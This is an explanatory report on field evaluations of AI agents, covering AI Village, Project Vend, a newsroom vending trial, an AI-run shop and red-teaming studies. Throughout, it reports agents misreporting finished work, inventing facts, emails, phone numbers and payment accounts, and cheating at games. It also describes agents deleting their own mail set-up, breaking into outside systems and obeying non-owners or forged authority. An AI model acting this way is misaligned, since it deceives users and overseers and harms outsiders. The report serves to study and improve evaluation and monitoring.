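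The same agent was still running in 2026, and its explanation had become more elaborate. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that by July it had run for more than 1,427 hours and had written a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" about an intelligent adversary in its system. On 22 June the organisers had asked all the other agents to help. Gemini ran some basic network tests and withdrew its theory when the results contradicted it. By the end of the afternoon it had published a website and a blog, according to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026). So a group of agents can also correct a false belief, at least when they are told to try.

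### Drift from the assigned goal

In the games contest, seven agents had five days to complete as many games as they could, and they completed none. GPT-5 spent a day and a half creating a score sheet and trying to share it. o3 spent nearly the whole contest looking for a spreadsheet that probably didn't exist. When the organisers reminded it of the goal, it played one session of the number puzzle 2048, said it would continue, and then went back to looking for the spreadsheet. AI Village traces this partly to o3's memory. o3 had added the new goal to its notes but hadn't removed the old to-do items, so it kept treating them as current.

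When one agent drifts from its goal, others may follow. In November 2025 the Village's goal was to start a blog and join the discussion on other people's blogs. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an outside observer's account, describes most of the Village following o3 into repairs on a project left over from October. Claude Opus 4.5, which had joined on 25 November, kept to the goal and answered its readers. This may have been because it was a better model, or because its new memory contained no October tasks.

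Agents can drift without leaving the subject, by preparing for the work instead of doing it. AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit* describes how, in July 2025, the organisers asked the agents to design a benchmark for themselves and then take it. The agents spent roughly the first ten days writing documents, until an organiser told them to start the tests. Kozobarich describes a faster example. The agents were discussing how they might use a tool for hiring humans to do physical tasks when somebody proposed a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes the plan included buried time capsules, environmental sensors, an analytics dashboard and a schedule covering 24 time zones. Each addition made some sense given the ones before it, and the agents had no set point at which to stop because nobody had said how large the project should be.

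Benchmark tasks have only one goal and a fixed end point, such as a passing test or a limit on steps. Both make it harder for an agent to drift. If an agent drifts anyway and runs out of steps, its score doesn't show why it failed.

### Progress that agents reported but had not made

Once the agents started testing themselves, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed 95 tests and seemed to do far better than the rest. For many of those tests, it had done only a small part of the work, such as writing a podcast script without recording the podcast. Opus 4 also decided when each test was finished, so it could move on faster by setting a low standard.

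Some of its false reports look like misreadings of the screen. It announced a victory in Minesweeper after flagging four of the ten mines, misreading the remaining-mines counter as 000 when it showed 006. In the merchandise contest it reported twice as many sales as it had made, apparently because it misread its sales page. But honest misreadings should produce false reports of failure as well as success. The organisers have the impression, which they never checked by counting, that agents imagine success much more often than failure.

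False reports can also end up in the records that people use to judge the agents. Claude Opus 4.1 claimed to have won a game of Mahjong Solitaire during the games contest, but it hadn't matched a single pair of tiles. AI Digest's timeline has summaries written by a language model, with a warning that they may be inaccurate. The summary for that week names Opus 4.1 as the likely winner, on the grounds that it finished the Mahjong game.

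Outcome-only grading, such as a program that checked the tiles, would have correctly recorded a failure regardless of what Opus 4.1 claimed, but it would not have recorded the false claim. A user can deal with a failure straight away if the agent admits it, whereas a false report may hide the failure until someone relies on the work.

### About 300 emails

In October 2025, the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty. They built a web page that helps people check which benefits they can claim, and four Claude agents set out to promote it by email. According to Tekofsky, one charity, Heifer International, replied and turned them down in two separate messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the tool and that this was "social proof". Claude Haiku 4.5 later wrote that Heifer had adopted it.

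Opus 4.1 had understood its own rejection correctly, but it didn't connect it with Sonnet 4.5's version, which was also in its memory. Its claims grew over dozens of emails until it was claiming that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the reasoning behind these emails, though a later search of the Village's reasoning summaries found such intentions in some other cases.

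A misunderstood letter can't be the whole explanation, because the Claude agents also made up claims when nobody had given them any real figures to cite. For their next goal the agents built a daily word puzzle, and the Claude agents invented teachers who used it in class, health organisations that had installed it, and testimonials. Most of the agents started out accurately and began to make things up after five to ten emails, although Sonnet 4.5 made things up from the beginning. A benchmark that asked for one email and then reset the agent would therefore have collected mostly accurate emails. Outcome-only grading would also have missed the problem if it checked only that the agent had built a working page and sent the messages.

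Over about two weeks, the Claude agents tried to send some 300 emails, most containing false claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses. GPT-5 sent seven emails with similar faults. Tekofsky credits Gemini 2.5 Pro with sending seven truthful ones, but several Claude agents only started to go wrong around their seventh email.

The organisers responded by telling the agents not to send unsolicited messages. They later added a tool that agents must use to ask permission before contacting a stranger, and they approve a request only if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient.

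### What newer models do differently

Most of the models in these episodes have since been replaced by newer ones, and the review of 2025 already found large improvements by the end of that year. Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly twice the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing 15 chess matches to its 8. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, and *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* add observations from 2026:

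| Behaviour in 2025 | Newer model that improved on it | Related behaviour in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 invented a phone and a budget | GPT-5.2 had not done this by February 2026 | Gemini models still made up data |
| o3 left assigned goals for spreadsheets | GPT-5.2 had not done this by February 2026 | GPT-5.4 kept searching the Village's history as a kind of busywork |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro despaired and gave up | Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks | Gemini 3.1 turned a routine note into a warning of danger |
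| GPT-4o kept pausing itself and GPT-4.1 repeated itself | GPT-5.4 did neither | Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, sometimes just waited |

In a recent example of memory distorting a fact, Gemini 3.1 made a sensible list of discussion threads to avoid on a social network for AI agents, because the agents in them were talking in circles. When it next condensed its memory, it rewrote the list as a set of forbidden threads that threatened "context collapse within the simulation".

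Truthfulness improved less evenly than persistence. The organisers concluded that agents of late 2025 tended to be more truthful than earlier ones, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which joined the Village that autumn, soon sent some of the worst emails. GPT-5.5 cheated at the word game Wordle in 2026. However, agents with practically unachievable goals, such as reducing global suffering, haven't resorted to desperate measures. The organisers think this may be because nobody rewards or selects the agents for success.

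In 2026 the organisers ran the charity fundraiser again, with newer models and a similar number of hours, and the agents raised $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total. The fall in donations is weak evidence of whether the models had improved, partly because the circumstances had changed. The 2026 agents produced more than their predecessors had, including several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. The main donors in 2025 had been people who watched the agents and chatted with them, but by 2026 the chat was closed to humans and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents also did most of their promotion on sites for other AI agents. Kozobarich adds that they had rules against approaching strangers, and that they put more effort into proving their donation links were genuine than into finding donors.

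### Faults of the models or faults of the set-up

The organisers describe the Village as a source of existence proofs, since another run might have gone differently. Each model has only one instance, with one history, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief in bugs could have started with a few unlucky clicks. The agents also interfere with one another, and a strong model may lose hours because of a weak one's mistake. Nearly all of them work by looking at a screen and moving a mouse, which models do badly. Kapoor and colleagues' survey includes an estimate that the tasks agents can manage this way are 40 to 100 times shorter than those they can manage through text.

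A critic could therefore argue that the failures come from the set-up, and that the same models would behave sensibly in better conditions. The organisers partly tested this in a few experiments by giving one of the Village's goals to a single agent. It was typically about as effective as the whole group, so crowding is unlikely to be the main reason the agents achieved so little. But ten agents should get more done than one, so the time they waste on each other may be cancelling out the extra labour. The organisers give no figures for these reruns, and they compare only effectiveness, not whether an agent working alone invents fewer facts or drifts less.

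Working in a group sometimes helped the agents. In the original games contest, they copied each other's better choices and scored higher as a result. When the organisers reran the contest without letting the agents share information, each one stuck with the first game it found.

Binksmith reports that the organisers tested the Village's scaffold by adding a second Opus 4.5 and running it in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for coding agents. Over four months they noticed no major difference between the two agents. This is decent evidence that the Village's scaffold doesn't limit a recent model much more than other general-purpose scaffolds would. It is weaker evidence about the models of early 2025, which struggled far more with the mouse.

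Some of the failures also occur without the conditions that critics would blame. When the organisers gave agents fresh memories and asked them to build personal websites, o3 made up a person called Alex Doe for its site. It needed neither a long history nor other agents. DeepSeek-V3.2 works only through text commands, so a graphical interface can't be the reason it accused GPT-5. The tendency to invent things therefore seems to come largely from the models, while memory and the group chat determine how long an invention lasts and how many agents act on it. Gemini's misclicks did depend on the interface, since an agent that never used a mouse wouldn't have made them.

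Not every user will provide better conditions. A company that employs agents for months will probably want them to remember earlier work and share information, and both features passed on errors in the Village. In June 2026 the organisers released more than a year of the agents' transcripts to researchers, and AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for studying them. Researchers could use the transcripts to count how often a false claim begins with one agent and how many others repeat it. The organisers' own posts illustrate this mainly through examples.

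## Failures that appear among real people, money and live systems

The agents in the AI Village mostly misled themselves and one another. An agent that runs a shop also has to deal with customers who bargain, lie about the rules and try a new story when the last one fails. Mistakes are also harder to undo. An evaluator can delete a sandbox and start again, but can't recall an email or make a colleague forget a salary that the agent posted in a group chat. Some of the people affected never agreed to take part in a test.

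Evaluators can avoid these problems by simulating the people. Usually a second language model plays the customer, following the evaluator's instructions, for example to return a pair of shoes without a receipt. Every agent then gets the same customer, the evaluator can rerun the conversation, and nobody loses money. But a simulated customer does only what the evaluator specifies or the second model generates. That probably wouldn't include forging the minutes of a board meeting to get free snacks, as a journalist did in one of the trials below. Real customers also talk to each other, so a trick that works once can spread.

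### Project Vend's first month

In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had a starting balance and instructions to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and message its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

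The customers and their payments were real, but the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesalers without telling the agent. The results are therefore evidence of how an agent treats customers, but little evidence of how real suppliers would treat an agent.

Claudius was competent at research but poor at running a shop. It quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods when someone asked for a brand of chocolate milk, and it refused requests for harmful items. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take the same drink for free. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

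Claudius's steepest loss came after one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others joined in. It bought a lot of cubes and priced them below cost. Customers also talked it into giving out discount codes, which other customers then used to argue their own prices down. When an employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. An evaluator could easily script a customer who asks for a discount, but would be unlikely to anticipate a surge in demand for tungsten cubes.

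On 31 March Claudius invented a conversation with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee told it that Sarah didn't exist, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Claudius recovered after noticing that the date was April Fool's Day. It then recorded in its notes an imaginary meeting at which the security team explained the episode as a prank.

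Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this, but notes that parts of the set-up were deceptive and that Claudius had discovered some of the deception, for example that it was using Slack rather than the email its instructions mentioned. The staged parts of a field run may therefore cause some of the failures seen in it.

### What the second phase repaired

Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius, but it expected better tools, firmer instructions and stronger models to fix most of the faults. The second phase partly confirmed this. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 took over the business, which expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

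| Fault in phase one | Change in phase two | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sold goods below cost | The stock system always showed what Claudius had paid | Prices usually left a profit |
| Made up prices and delivery times on the spot | Claudius had to research both before answering | Higher prices and longer, more realistic waits |
| Gave away discounts and goods | A manager agent had to approve them, and prompts became firmer | Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |
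| Believed whatever customers told it | No new defences | Employees could still fool it |

Anthropic counts the compulsory research among the most effective changes. The manager agent, Seymour Cash, was much less useful. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same model, so Seymour shared many of the weaknesses it was supposed to correct. Anthropic suspects that the business began to make money despite Seymour's involvement. A third agent, which handled only custom merchandise, did better, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

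Each change's contribution is hard to determine because Anthropic altered the models, tools and instructions over the same months. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, so Claudius may have given fewer partly because fewer people asked. Simulated customers are better for measuring the effect of a single change because boredom doesn't alter their behavior.

Employees who tired of discounts tried other tricks. An engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, and both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee claimed, with no evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted on a name for the manager agent. Claudius believed it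 and, after more confusion, announced that a human called Mihir was the new chief executive. People stepped in each time, so the improved profits are evidence of what the agent can do when people are there to catch its mistakes.

### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

In November 2025 Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal try the set-ups from both phases. Joanna Stern's article about the trial, which To Vima republished, describes three weeks with a cabinet, a fridge and a touchscreen. The equipment had no locks or sensors to tell the agent what was happening, so Stern loaded the stock and logged it herself.

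The first version, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed its rules while only a few colleagues were in the chat. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius declared a free-for-all. Another cited an invented company rule, and Claudius cut all prices to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away, though Stern returned the PlayStation. By then Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red.

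After a week, Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash took over. For a while, Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story came back with forged papers, according to which the company existed to bring joy to the newsroom and its board had suspended Seymour's powers and all for-profit sales. Seymour discussed the papers with Claudius and accepted them, and everything was free again.

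A similar system was doing well in Anthropic's own offices, so profit depends heavily on the customers as well as the agent. Another explanation, from Anthropic and Andon Labs, is that the agent may have lost track of its instructions because the conversation had grown so long. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, added that the model had fewer safeguards than the public versions. Both may have contributed, but the conversation was long because of the journalists.

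Neither group of customers resembles the general public. Andon Labs' other machines at the time had similar customers, since its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) places all seven in the offices of AI companies or businesses close to the field. Few ordinary shoppers will work through 140 messages to get a free packet of crisps.

### A shop with human staff

Andon Labs opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco on 1 April 2026. Andon Labs had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and given an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude models, $100,000 and a debit card, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, and it now plans their shifts. The staff open the shop, fill the shelves and watch for thieves.

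The shop has lost money. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* puts the early loss at about $13,000 and reports Luna's estimate that the shop needed to make around $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports revenue of about $20,000 after five months, or roughly $130 a day.

Reports of the total loss don't agree. Entrepreneur reports that the shop lost $62,000 in four months, while etailment reports that a little over $60,000 of the budget was left after five. Somebody may have confused the loss with the balance, or the two figures may include different costs. If the shop started with $100,000, took in $20,000 and has $60,000 left, it has spent $60,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and etailment puts the cost of the AI at about $20,000. That would leave about $2,500 for stock and wages, so Andon Labs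 is presumably paying some bills separately, which would make the true loss larger than the fall in the budget.

Some of Luna's decisions clearly didn't help, such as charging $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. But Andon Labs didn't open a second shop under a human manager for comparison, and a person might also struggle to make a new boutique profitable at that rent. RetailOwner quotes Axel Backlund, one of Andon Labs' founders, as saying that Luna can do each task individually but may lack something more strategic. If he's right, Luna could score well on a benchmark that tested ordering, pricing and hiring separately.

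Luna managed its staff leniently and carelessly. Entrepreneur reports that Luna approved every time-off request, including last-minute ones that left the shop unstaffed and forced it to close. It posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel. When a worker asked for an advance on her pay, Luna offered to send the money through the payment service Venmo, where it had no account. Claudius had invented payment details a year earlier, so newer models can still make this kind of error.

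One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it and let the problem go on for months, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for its policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out. People raised the question and made the final decision, although the title of Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) attributes the firing to the agent.

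Luna was still lenient when it ran on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. In July, an employee warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Andon Labs has also replayed the dismissal case on seven models, so their responses to the same situation can be compared, which isn't possible in the shop. However, the employee in a replay can't react to what the model does.

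Leniency is a fault only by some standards. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, welcomes Luna's kindness to its staff and mentions tests in which more ruthless models made more money. An evaluator who graded the shop on profit alone would prefer those models.

### A study designed to provoke failures

Claudius's customers found its weaknesses while having fun. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, recruited 20 AI researchers to look deliberately for weaknesses in a group of agents. For two weeks, the researchers sometimes made ordinary requests and sometimes tried to deceive the agents or break the system.

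The study used OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that connects a model to messaging services, memory and tools. Four of the agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own isolated virtual machine, an email account and a place in a group chat, and could rewrite its own instructions. Each had an owner with authority over it, but other people could also talk to it.

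Many of the failures involved authority. Agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, and some disclosed private information. The study also found agents that took destructive actions, wasted computing resources, accepted false identities or passed unsafe practices on to one another. In some cases, outsiders gained partial control of a system. Several agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that they hadn't.

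In one case, a researcher who wasn't an agent's owner asked the agent to keep a secret and later to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the mail provider's server. The agent had asked for confirmation before doing so, but it asked the researcher rather than its owner.

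Shapira and colleagues claim that such vulnerabilities exist under realistic conditions, and one documented case is enough to show this. They say they didn't try to estimate failure rates. Their design wouldn't have allowed it, because participants were looking for failures and the paper presents selected cases instead of a count of all attempts.

Suppose a deceptive request has a 1 in 200 chance of working. If 20 people each make 10 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.995^{200}$, or about 63%. The study would probably report the failure, even though most owners might never see it. If the request worked half the time, the study would report the same failure, and a reader of the case alone couldn't tell which rate was true. An owner needs to know the success rate and how many people are likely to try.

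Some of the failures may be due to the set-up rather than the models. OpenClaw's developers advise against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's channels, and the study didn't follow that advice. It also gave the agents freer use of their machines than the default settings do. Real owners may ignore the advice too, but the study doesn't show how many do.

The agents also did some things right. When a researcher asked one to watch its files until nothing changed, it stopped after about three minutes. An owner once panicked and took down an agent that seemed stuck in an endless conversation with another, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. When the researchers then set up such a conversation on purpose, the agents started their own project on how agents should coordinate and ended the conversation themselves after about an hour.

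### What open tests cost outsiders

The 20 researchers had volunteered, but the effects spread beyond them. The agent that wiped its email later posted a long account of the incident on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and somebody else's agent listed that agent as an offender for stealing a password. Nobody was hurt, since the password was fictional, but an agent that spreads accusations about a real person could do more damage.

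These experiments affected people who had no say in them. Strangers received some of the AI Village's false emails. The agent that published an iPhone app for Kapoor and colleagues gave Apple's reviewers an invented phone number. Luna interviewed about 20 applicants with its camera off, and at least one learned that the interviewer was an AI only after mentioning the missing video. Each of these harms is small, but published results are likely to leave them out, because a shop's accounts include what Luna spent on candles but not the time of an applicant it rejected.

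Agents with internet access can also affect computer systems whose owners don't know about the test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute carried out 122 runs with live internet access and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of them, or about 8% of runs. At that rate, a developer who made thousands of runs would have to expect hundreds of incidents. Isolating the agents reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

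### Ways to limit the harm

Isolating agents protects outsiders by removing the conditions that the evaluator wants to observe. If the AI Village's agents had been unable to send real emails, no stranger would have received a false claim, but no charity would have written back and nobody would have seen the agents present a rejection as an endorsement. Evaluators can use a setup between a sealed sandbox and an open test, though each such setup also changes what they can learn.

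Researchers who run field tests can restrict them to people who have agreed to take part, as Anthropic did with its employees and the newsroom. But people who know they are in a test may try harder than ordinary customers to break the agent, or may be more forgiving of it. Workers need more protection than shoppers because they depend on the shop for their income. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs itself formally employs the staff of Andon Market and guarantees their pay. This keeps Luna's mistakes from costing them their wages, but it also lets them be more relaxed about a bad manager than other workers could be.

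A test with real people can still use some fictional data. In one case, Shapira and colleagues invented an owner with a bank account and an address, then checked whether the owner's agent would reveal these details to someone else. It did. No real bank customer was harmed, and the researchers still learned what they wanted to know, which was how the agent responded to a person with a plausible story.

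A spending limit caps the financial damage. The newsroom could let Claudius fail completely because failure cost little more than $1,000. The limit doesn't prevent other harm, such as an agent publishing someone's salary, and a test with a small budget may not show what the agent would do with larger sums.

Evaluators can also require a person to approve any step that is hard to reverse. Anthropic gave Claudius no access to payment systems so that it would always check with a human before buying anything. Approval works only if the approver has the right authority and is willing to refuse. The agent that wiped its email had asked the wrong person, and Seymour Cash approved roughly eight out of nine requests. A human presumably also had to approve the PlayStation order.

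An approver who stops every bad decision makes the agent look better than it is. To prevent this, the evaluator can record each request before anyone answers it. A request for a PlayStation then counts as a failure even if nobody buys one. The evaluator still can't learn what would have happened if the request had been approved, such as whether the agent would have noticed the shortfall in its accounts and changed its behavior.

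Evaluators sometimes have to intervene to protect people, even if they learn less about the agent as a result. Etailment reports that Andon Labs stepped in several times because Luna had overlooked employment law. Andon Labs might have learned more by waiting to see whether Luna corrected itself, but the staff would have suffered the consequences.

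## How a field run is set up, recorded and judged

Andon Labs protected Luna's staff when it stepped in over employment law, but it also changed the run it was observing. Readers can take such help into account only if somebody records what people did, when and why. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten open-world evaluations from 2025 and early 2026, and almost all lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of the ability under test, a record of human help, public logs, and costs reported alongside the results.

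To fill these gaps, they recommend that evaluators state what they are measuring, rehearse, decide when people may help, monitor the run live, analyse and publish the logs, and report the cost. CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) is their attempt to work this way regularly. Its first experiment was the iPhone app, and in its second, agents tried to do AI research.

### Stating the ability under test

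In early 2026, two companies had agents write large programs from scratch. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had agents write a C compiler, which took two weeks. The compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of tests written for GCC, a standard free compiler, and it could compile the Linux kernel, the database PostgreSQL and the game *Doom*. Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes a code editor, had hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents write a web browser in a week. They produced more than a million lines of code, and the browser could display simple websites.

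Enthusiasts saw both projects as months of expert work done in days, while critics tried the programs and ran into trouble. Kapoor and colleagues recount users' complaints that the compiler failed on "hello world", the first program most beginners write, and that the browser's welcome page hung. The code the compiler produced was also less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Once the compiler reached about 100,000 lines, the agents' bug fixes started to break things that had worked before.

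One side was judging the ability to work productively for days on a well-specified program, and the other was judging the ability to produce software that strangers can rely on. The evidence is strong for the first ability and much weaker for the second. Neither company had said clearly which ability its project was meant to demonstrate. Kapoor and colleagues don't blame the companies, since these were among the first experiments of their kind and the reaction was hard to predict.

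Evaluators who state in advance what a run is meant to test also know what to measure. To test endurance, they could track how many tests the program passes each day and how often a person has to restart the agents. To test usability, they would do better to give the program to a few programmers who had no part in the project and see whether it works on their machines.

The statement should also cover what the agent starts with. An engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, in about a week and for about $1,100. The new version covered 94% of the original's programming interface. But Next.js already had extensive tests for the agent to work against, and an existing tool, Vite, supplied much of the functionality. The result is good evidence that an agent can rebuild a well-tested program, but much weaker evidence that it could design one.

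CRUX #1 tested whether an agent could get an app through Apple's submission process. A developer has to obtain signing certificates, prepare screenshots, publish a privacy policy, answer compliance questions and deal with Apple's reviewers. Benchmarks had already tested coding thoroughly, so the evaluators asked for a simple app. The run would succeed if the app appeared in the App Store. The evaluators also counted how often people had to help, and separated unavoidable help from help the agent shouldn't have needed.

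### Rehearsing

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, the scaffold that Shapira and colleagues also used. It had a virtual Mac, an email account, an Apple developer account and an account on GitHub, a site for storing code. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees. Two rehearsals then exposed several faults in the scaffold, which the evaluators fixed before the main run.

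The evaluators stopped the rehearsals before the submission stage because they didn't want to fill Apple's queue with test apps, so the ability under test went largely unrehearsed. The agent later lost track of its credentials, invented a phone number for Apple's form and used most of its budget waiting for a decision. All three problems arose in the part that hadn't been rehearsed. A mock-up of the form with an artificial delay might have revealed some of them.

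Too much rehearsal can also be a problem. If evaluators keep adjusting the scaffold to one task until the agent succeeds, the final run partly measures their adjustments. Kapoor and colleagues limited this by keeping most of OpenClaw's default settings, though they changed the instructions, gave the agent wider permissions on its machine and had it check for news from Apple more often. Readers need a list of such changes and the number of rehearsals to judge how much of a success is due to the agent.

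### Deciding when people may help

In about the first 45 minutes of the main run, the agent wrote an app for breathing exercises, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything for review. Apple took ten days to approve the app. The evaluators had told the agent that it was in a test and that they would count unnecessary requests for help, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs.

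People intervened five times:

| What people did | Reason | Counted against the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a security dialog | Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs | No |
| Logged in to the developer account | Apple's security requirements | No |
| Restarted OpenClaw | The software had crashed | No |
| Approved the app's release | Apple's policy requires a person's approval | No |
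| Suggested that the agent reuse its earlier credentials | The agent couldn't find them | Yes |

The crash is the debatable entry. Kapoor and colleagues treated it as an infrastructure fault, and they acknowledge that this took judgement. But OpenClaw, the scaffold, is part of the agent, so someone relying on the agent to publish an app would have found that it had stopped working. Leaving the crash out makes more sense for judging what the model could achieve with a sturdier scaffold than for judging whether this agent can be left alone for ten days.

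The record of the lost credentials also needs more detail than a count. A member of the team suggested using the earlier credentials and offered to deal with the two-factor login. The agent searched its memory but didn't try to log in. It found a key for Apple's programming interface still stored in a hidden folder and used that to resume checking on the app. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the agent could authenticate itself but had lost track of what it already had. Without a record of what the person suggested and what the agent then did, a reader couldn't tell this from a case in which the person solved the problem.

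Human help can determine whether an agent succeeds. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and his collaborators asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to train a small neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. When the agents worked alone, both failed and resorted to reward hacking. With human guidance, Claude Code succeeded, and its network could do multi-step calculations that weren't in its training data. The researchers reported both conditions, so readers can see what the guidance contributed. A report of the guided run alone would have made the agent look more independent than it was.

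### What the count of interventions missed

Apple's review form had a field for a phone number, and the agent didn't have one. It could have asked the evaluators, as it did about the credentials, but it entered a made-up number from a range reserved for fiction. Apple approved the app anyway, and neither the outcome nor the list of interventions showed that the number was made up. The evaluators discovered it later in the logs.

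Kapoor and colleagues therefore count two errors in the run, only one of which required intervention. Counting only interventions makes an agent that invents a phone number look better than one that asks for it. The evaluators suspect that their instructions about unnecessary requests may have encouraged the agent to make up the number. A fairer measure would count invented facts and other silent workarounds along with requests for help, although someone has to find them first.

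The logs also showed that, while waiting for Apple, the agent began to hand status checks to subagents (helper agents that start without the main agent's long history) and to keep shorter daily notes. Nobody had asked it to save money, but the running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has visible formatting errors. Apple's review process, like the test suites in SWE-bench, can therefore pass defective work. The defects count against any claim that the agent makes good apps, but not against the claim that it can get an app through the submission process. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the run provides no evidence of how the agent would have handled a rejection.

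### Monitoring the run live

The evaluators checked on the agent once a day, mainly to see whether it had stalled, which wasn't enough to catch the phone number before it reached Apple. The AI Village organisers had the same problem on a larger scale when they discovered the Claude agents' 300 or so emails only after the agents had tried to send them.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend a second agent that reviews the first one's actions as they happen and flags anything odd. For long runs, this is more practical than having a person watch, but it may not be reliable. A made-up phone number looks like any other, so to catch one, the monitor would need evidence that the agent had never received a number. If both agents run on the same model, they may also miss the same problems, as Claudius and its manager did in Project Vend.

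The evaluators must also decide what happens when the monitor raises an alarm. If it only notifies a person, the agent may finish the action before anybody responds. A monitor that blocks the action protects outsiders but, like a human approver, can make the agent look better than it is. This distortion matters less to a company that plans to use the agent with the same monitor.

### Reporting the cost

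CRUX #1 cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest was spent on checking for news while the agent waited. The evaluators had it check every five minutes, or 2,880 times in ten days. OpenClaw's default of every half hour would have meant 480 checks. The evaluators believe that changes to the scaffold could have cut the total cost by a factor of ten.

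This breakdown matters because the experiment was partly a warning about spam. A cost of $1,000 per app would deter most spammers, but $25 per app is much less of an obstacle, with the initial $50 and eight hours of work spread over thousands of submissions. The evaluators told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them.

In the ten evaluations that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, reported costs ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to task difficulty. Costs are most informative alongside the agent's progress, because a larger budget might have changed the result for an agent that was still improving when its money ran out, but probably not for one that had been stuck for days. Computing costs also leave out people's time, and the CRUX #2 team spent more than a hundred hours reading logs.

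### Reading the logs

A log is useful only if it includes what the reviewer needs to answer their question. Kirgis and colleagues, in their work on log analysis, divide a log into what the agent received, what it did, and what it submitted, with the grader's decision included in the last part. The record of actions may be enough to show whether an agent can operate a website, but a reviewer deciding whether it cheated also needs the instructions and constraints. These can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each add some. In a field run, the log should also include every message from a person.

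Evaluators next decide what the analysis must establish. For example, they may want to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database. Such events are rare and easy to confirm, so Kirgis and colleagues advise designing the search to miss as few as possible, even if it also flags many harmless actions. Evaluators who want to know how often agents do something also need to limit false alarms, which inflate the count.

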